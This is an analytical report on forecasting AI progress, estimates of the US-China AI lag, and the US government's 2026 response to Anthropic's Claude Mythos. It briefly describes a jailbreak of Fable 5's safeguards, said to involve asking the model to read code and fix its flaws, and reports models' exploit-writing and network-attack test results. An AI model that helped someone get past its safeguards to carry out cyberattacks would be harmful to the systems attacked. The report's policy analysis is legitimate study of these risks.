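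Another survey suggests that people can forecast well from public results alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. About 73 per cent had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually no more than five years. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Todd made his forecast of 32 per cent for the end of 2026 more than half a year after theirs, which should have given him an advantage.

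These forecasters did worse on cyberattacks. They expected the best model to score 62 per cent on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and it scored 82. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. But they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, predicting 88 per cent when the result was 80.9. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and Epoch AI found that this half was no more accurate than the rest.

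A good record in one year also did not guarantee a good forecast in the next. The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421, then made new predictions in January 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that the prediction for software tasks already looked too low by early March.

The direction of error also depends on what people forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications.

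### The missing officials

None of these studies scores officials as a separate group. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a round of the LEAP panel held in August and September 2025, with 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Officials might resemble the think-tank staff, whose work is closest to theirs, or the public, if few of them follow AI. A civil servant's private forecast may also differ from what the department publishes, which colleagues and ministers may have softened.

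*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey of current and former American officials. Dozens of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would lose control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked in the Defense Department. The survey gives some idea of officials' private views and counts against the view that they all dismiss AI. But "dozens" does not show what share of officials hold this view, and those who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey.

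Their answers also give little indication of how well they would predict the next model's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. An official who fears eventually losing control of AI could therefore still underestimate what it will do next year.

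### Canada's intelligence analysts

Government forecasters can be very good. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by 15 Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the unit that advises the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the analysts attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, using a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. Outside experts later checked what had happened. After dropping forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts, all of which covered about a year or less.

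The analysts put 94 per cent of these on the right side of 50 per cent. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of the events. The second is the improvement from distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. The third is the penalty for poor calibration, a mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The second number is 76 per cent of the first, compared with about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

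The analysts' remaining fault was too little confidence. Events they gave a 75 per cent chance usually happened more often than that. The analysts were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to ministers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend every forecast to sceptical managers made the analysts careful.

Canada's analysts were also outsiders, since they could not sit in on cabinet meetings in the countries they covered. People at a distance from a subject can therefore still forecast it well. The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found good calibration in another 2,013 forecasts and no support for the idea that easy questions explained the analysts' results.

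Good results on politics may not carry over to AI. Many of the Canadian forecasts were for no change, for example that neither of two countries would start an offensive war in the next six months. Governments and alliances mostly do stay the same over six months. AI capabilities keep rising, so a forecaster who expects little change will nearly always underestimate them. The Canadian analysts also dealt with many countries, so their errors were less likely to coincide. Even for large crowds, accuracy depends on the subject. A study of about a million forecasts found them generally accurate across 12 fields but biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

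The correction that worked for the Canadian analysts shows how badly a lesson from politics could travel. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability *f* with

*f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), with *a* = 2.2,

which pushes forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent becomes 92. The typical gap between forecasts and reality fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The same formula would have turned the superforecasters' average of 9.7 per cent for the AI achievements into 0.7 per cent, making a bad forecast much worse. Mandel and Barnes advised other agencies against making their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record.

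## Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released about four months earlier. R1 was also cheap, and anyone could download it. American share prices fell. The National Security Council began to examine R1, and President Trump's press secretary said he saw it as a "wake-up call" for American companies (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025).

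Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior American officials, including members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before the company released its first reasoning model. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek arrived five months later, according to the Washington Times (2025).

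So OpenAI's figure was right. In the week after R1's release, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, put the American lead at three to six months in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, close to what OpenAI had said before R1 caused alarm. People were surprised that a Chinese company had caught up first. OpenAI had referred only to its competition in general, which a listener in Washington could easily have taken to mean Google or Anthropic. They were also surprised by R1's low cost, which could not be predicted from a lead measured in months.

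By Mulligan's account, OpenAI was as surprised as the government. It had built the frontier model itself, but that did not give it a close view of DeepSeek's work. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on competition with China, told The Washington Times that export controls had pushed Chinese engineers to look for methods that better-supplied American laboratories did not need. If so, people in those laboratories were prone to mirror-imaging, the assumption that others work as they do. The story of the briefing comes from only one side, and from someone with a reason to present it as useful.

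The four-month gap also applied only to released models. OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1, and released it in April 2025. On Epoch AI's capability index, R1 scores 139 and o3 scores 147. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scores 145, so it may not have matched o3 even nine months after o3 was announced, though the margins of error overlap.

### The official tests

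In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September and found that they lagged behind the best American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". In November the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's.

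In the spring of 2026, CAISI published its first prominent estimate of the lag in months. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking.

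UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures a slightly different gap, between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It covers only cyber capabilities, but both of the open models it reports on are Chinese, so the results are comparable. The models were tested on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. They were also tested on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

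| Model | Tester and subject | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
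| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

AISI's main finding was that recent open models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This estimate fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning.

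Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it within a week. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 did not run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The two institutes did not estimate how many months K3 trails American models. They had calculated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error.

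### How test scores become months

No test measures months directly. CAISI begins by giving many models the same tasks and recording which ones each model solves. It then applies item response theory, which psychologists developed for school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

In CAISI's method, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the results, so hard tasks provide more information about a strong model than easy tasks do. It weights five domains equally (cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning), as well as the tests within each domain. The DeepSeek evaluation used 16 tests and 35 models.

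CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore solves it 93 per cent of the time.

The last step is to find when American models first reached the Chinese model's score. The analyst lists the models that set a national record when they came out, and either picks the one with the closest score or draws a trend line through them. CAISI does both. Its line starts with o1 because reasoning models began a new trend.

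In the invented example below, three American models each set a record, and a Chinese model appears in November. The example uses plain percentages instead of the fitted abilities.

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American A | January | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| American B | May | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| American C | September | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Chinese D | November | 85 | 30 | 57.5 |

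In mathematics, D scores halfway between B and C. If American progress was steady, American models passed that level in July, which puts D four months behind. In software, D scores halfway between A and B, a level American models passed in March, which puts it eight months behind. Averaging the two scores gives a lag of 6.5 months. Adding a second mathematics test with the same scores would raise D's average to 66.7, equal to B's new average, and cut the lag to six months. CAISI prevents this last effect by weighting domains equally, but the choice of domains can still affect the estimate.

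An analyst who does not assume steady progress can only say which models D falls between. That implies a lag of two to six months in mathematics and six to ten months in software.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a similarly uneven record. It beat Opus 4.6, which is about two months older, on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But it scored 44 per cent to Opus 4.6's 60 on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46 to 63 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score a margin of 28 points either way, equivalent to less than a month of progress at the recent American rate. That margin accounts for noise in the tests but not for the choice of tests, which has a much larger effect.

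### Disputes over the method

According to DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old. CAISI replied that companies choose which results to publish. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. Two of the nine tests in its main comparison also used non-public questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out.

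This is a good reason for private tests, but outsiders cannot check them. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and had not yet published a full description when it used the results. The American models also led on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives some reassurance that their advantage does not depend on secret questions. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, Opus 4.8 at 38 and GPT-5.5 at 41. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on the same test, which suggests that the testers' set-up can change a score by a few points.

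CAISI took steps to test the Chinese models fairly. It ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out mistakes. It used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests; without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. AISI did no special elicitation, and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly as a result.

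Other indices produce very different estimates. The independent tester Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted index that gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag on this index and on Epoch AI's, which also uses item response theory.

| Index | Lag by nearest models | Lag by trend lines |
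|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of index affects the estimate more than the choice of arithmetic does. scaling01 regards the first index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the second as a measure of general ability, which seems fair. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that any single figure hides which capabilities the open models have matched. Kimi K3, for example, led a public ranking for building web pages at its release, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, the British and American testers found it far behind in hacking.

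Gaps expressed as percentages cause more confusion. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. Such a gap shrinks when both countries approach the maximum score, even if the lag in months stays the same. In the invented example, D scores less than 6 per cent below C in mathematics but is four months behind.

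Cost comparisons depend even more on which models the tester compares. CAISI excluded American models that were clearly weaker than V4 Pro or clearly more expensive per token, the unit of text by which companies charge, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, its equal on short hacking tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's comparison is useful to a customer who wants the best American alternative. AISI's is more useful to someone defending a network, because an attacker could run V4 Pro against the network about 70 times for the $85 that one full run of Opus 4.5 costs, a difference that the lag in months does not measure.

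### What the companies say

Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in July 2026 that the United States led China by six to nine months on average. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that he also blamed Chinese companies for distillation, which means training their own models on the output of American ones, and said the lead could have been a year to 18 months without it.

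Anthropic wants the government to tighten export controls. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes the company as a consistent supporter of such controls, and Congress was preparing new ones when Chhabra spoke. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, calls for tighter controls on chips and an end to distillation, which together might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The case for these measures is strongest if the current lead is moderate. If China were years behind, there would be no hurry, and if it had already caught up, the controls would seem to have failed.

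An estimate of six to nine months suits that case well, but it also agrees with CAISI's estimates of six and eight months and with Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023. Anthropic's interest is therefore no reason to reject the figure. The claim that the lead would be longer without distillation is harder to check, because nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without it. According to Just Security, OpenAI has told a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the output of American models. This is evidence of distillation, but it does not show how many months distillation saved. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical reading of the May paper, lists seven unfounded assumptions in it, the first being that the next two years will decide the competition.

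The paper also shows that China's chip production would be a poor proxy for its AI capability. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. An analyst with only this figure would probably have put China several years behind, as analysts of uranium ore did with the first Soviet bomb. Anthropic attributes the much smaller actual lag to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, none of which would appear in a count of chips made in China.

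Chinese companies have their own reasons to choose flattering numbers. Z.ai, for example, listed its shares in January 2026 and plans to raise more money. It placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, none of them on hacking. In August, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity test. If broader tests confirm this, the lag in hacking has shrunk considerably since July, but Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 higher than CAISI did, which is a reason to wait for those tests.

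DeepSeek's own estimate was fairly modest. Its technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. That is a wider gap than the two months CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's test results, but narrower than the eight months CAISI measured in its own tests.

### Better or only more independent

These estimates are hard to check because no later event shows how large the lag was. The CIA's forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb could be compared with the date of the Soviet test in 1949, but an estimate of the AI lag can only be compared with more evaluations of the models.

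CAISI's estimate of the overall gap is useful mainly because it is independent of the companies, so officials no longer have to take OpenAI's or DeepSeek's word. But Epoch AI, which is not a government body, reached about the same answer. CAISI is also not free from politics, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had publicly celebrated its first result. Still, not all of its findings have pleased the administration. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) points out that CAISI's trend lines in May 2026 showed the American lead growing. Two months later, CAISI reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2.

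Official testing did improve the estimate for hacking. Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so there would otherwise have been little evidence of its hacking ability. CAISI and AISI used different tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Otherwise, evaluators could have mistaken refusals for inability and underestimated the American lead.

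CAISI's official estimate of an eight-month gap compares the best publicly released models from each country, so it leaves out unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* estimates a gap of less than two months, but a commenter there puts it at about six months when unreleased models are counted. Estimates based on released models will understate the American lead whenever American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

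A lag is also backward-looking. It gives the age of the American models that China has now matched, but someone defending a network wants to know when attackers will have the capabilities of today's best American models. The two are equal only if both countries keep improving at the same pace. AISI calls the gap time to prepare, but warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index and found that it would reach the level of Mythos in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release, although the backward-looking lag was only about five or six months.

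Officials could turn the lag into a testable forecast. If the lag stays at eight months, a Chinese model should match GPT-5.5 on CAISI's full set of tests around December 2026.

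## The US government's response to Claude Mythos, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. American officials had to judge the model. Officials can go wrong in three ways when a new capability appears, though critics often treat Washington's response as a single failure. They may not know about the capability, which is the failure that distance from the research frontier explains best. Some of them may know but not tell the colleagues who need to know. Or the right people may know and still not act, which distance explains least.

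| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos |
| March | Anthropic warns senior officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; bank chiefs meet the Treasury secretary |
| 21 April | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, still has no access |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public |
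| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models |
| 26 June | It exempts some users of Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

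Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network was undefended and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

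AISI later tested the newer version that Anthropic's partners had, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the improvement. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also found that an early version was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking tests, while the partners' version was well ahead. So even a skilled official tester with access had at first published results for a weaker model than the one in use.

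Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of three to 13 months. The leap was clearest in writing exploits, the code that turns a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

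### Not knowing

Officials had received many general warnings before Mythos. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed the Chinese spying campaign in which its coding tool did most of the work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had also warned that advanced models were starting to find large numbers of previously unknown flaws, as CFR recalled after the Mythos announcement. Officials could tell from these warnings where AI capabilities were heading, but not when a model like Mythos would arrive.

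Officials who forecast from published test results would have expected hacking ability at the level of Mythos too late. Epoch AI's trend, extended correctly, reaches that level in about November 2026, seven months after Mythos did. Even this comparison gives officials information they did not have, since Epoch AI calculated the trend only in June. Better expertise would not have removed the error, because the missing information was inside Anthropic.

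Anthropic told senior US officials about Mythos fairly quickly, so they already knew of it when it was announced in April. By 29 March the company was warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain: AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier, which would be about two weeks after Anthropic's own staff first used the model. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies about AI security and cyberattacks about a week before the announcement.

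Nobody has published what the government expected before those warnings, so there is no forecast to check. The budget is weak evidence of what it expected. The president's 2027 request, written before the announcement, included $27 million for CAISI, while IFP estimates that everything the administration had asked CAISI to do would cost $84 million. An administration that expected a model like Mythos within months might have asked for more, but budgets depend on many things besides forecasts.

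The evidence that the government underestimated AI capabilities is more direct for foreign models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain: Global AI wars*, which draws on conversations with officials, reports that Chinese and Japanese developers had closed in on the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. The article does not give the agencies' earlier estimates, so the size of the error is unknown.

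### Knowing without telling the right people

CISA helps the operators of power grids, water systems and banks decide which weaknesses to fix. Anthropic says it briefed the agency before launching Mythos, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Two weeks after the launch, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the agency could not use it, although more than 40 companies and organisations could.

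CISA therefore knew roughly what Mythos could do but could not use it on the systems it helps protect. Other organisations were mostly using the model to search their own networks for vulnerabilities, which CISA could not do with a briefing alone.

The NSA was using Mythos and CAISI was reportedly testing it, while the Treasury was still negotiating for access. Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House as national cyber director, was trying to get the model for more civilian agencies. The NSA was using Mythos even though it is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

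The reason CISA was left out is unclear. Neither CISA nor Anthropic would comment, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside the agency had slowed it down. A private company's choice of partners is partly at fault if Anthropic withheld access, but the problem was CISA's own capacity if the agency never managed to ask.

### Knowing without acting

Officials acted at once to protect the financial system. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed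 the meeting and defended it as appropriate, noting that the bankers were already in town. The meeting looks improvised, which suggests that officials had no plan ready, but not that they underestimated the model.

Water and energy companies got less help. CISA would normally have led that work, but it had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts and as much as $707 million. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer and still had no permanent director. Its acting director joined early calls about Mythos but had little influence, and one person in the industry described the whole agency the same way.

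The cuts to CISA had little to do with anyone's opinion of AI. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associated the agency with a former director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Most of the cuts also came before Mythos existed. A better forecast of AI's hacking ability might not have led the White House to spare the agency. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. The agency has since told staff that it plans to hire more than 300 people.

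The dispute with Anthropic also hindered the government's response to Mythos. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes the model as a "hot potato" for officials, several of whom would not discuss it while the company was fighting its supply-chain designation in court.

Senior officials who took Mythos seriously still disagreed about what to do. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, reports that Bessent wanted stronger action and worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly. Cairncross, who had told the Senate that he had no technical background in cybersecurity, ran an office of 85 people. Trump called off an executive order on the subject hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued that the companies were already cooperating and that the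 order might slow American innovation. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross was told beforehand. Someone could accept Sacks's argument, which was about the drawbacks of acting, and still agree entirely with Bessent about what Mythos could do.

### The export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for cyberattacks. Soon after Fable's release on 9 June, researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. The government heard about it almost by accident on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

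The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) recounts that the NSA replied that it believed someone could indeed remove Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5.20 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter forbidding any foreign national to use Fable or Mythos without a licence. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody.

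Administration officials called the controls a last resort and thought Amazon's work gave them "proof" of a threat to national security, according to an account of the talks summarised by IAPP. They also had Anthropic's own statement that models like Mythos could do severe damage in the wrong hands. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). He denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the legal theory behind the controls novel, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis in public evidence for the fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models.

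Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration found a few minor, already known flaws. It found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that defenders ask such questions all the time and that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

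Both sides could be right about the facts, because they were answering different questions. The NSA judged whether anyone could get past the safeguards, and Anthropic had conceded at launch that no company could prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic and Moussouris asked whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. It could have, since Epoch AI found Mythos much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. A universal jailbreak, one that unlocked all of this ability, would have been serious. Anthropic says nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing, in which the US government and AISI took part.

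If officials took a narrow jailbreak as proof that the whole capability was available to anyone, they overestimated the danger. They may instead have feared that a narrow jailbreak would soon lead to a universal one, and acted early because a mistake would do serious harm. The government has not published its reasoning, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

CAISI was the obvious office to compare the jailbroken model's capabilities with those of other models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on the model's abilities. Yet CAISI's results apparently had little influence on the decision. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven officials who took part in the talks, none of them from CAISI.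 Fall joined a meeting with Anthropic the following Monday, after the controls had taken effect.

The officials who made the decision seem not to have received CAISI's results, although they may have received and ignored them. They did have technical advice from the NSA, which had reviewed the jailbreak, but it came from that one agency in about a day. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

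CAISI's position was already weak. After Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to stop its similar work while they implemented the order, according to Semafor. Transformer's sources say CAISI went on testing models, but that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By July, it was publishing assessments of Chinese models.

The controls also moved other governments further from the frontier. AISI, which had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, lost access to Mythos along with other foreign users, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed it.

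Bessent, who had helped raise the alarm, then joined the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted American organisations that use Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls.

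Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the technique during the 18 days before the government reversed its decision, so the reversal does not prove that the original fear was exaggerated. But *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) cites a source at the company who said that the flaws found with the technique had already been known and patched. Blocking a single technique would also have been a poor remedy if officials had believed that Fable's safeguards were failing in general.

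### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 13 June an administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as threats to national security. Less than two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Officials may have learned something about GPT-5.6 in between, or they may have been trying to treat OpenAI and Anthropic alike.

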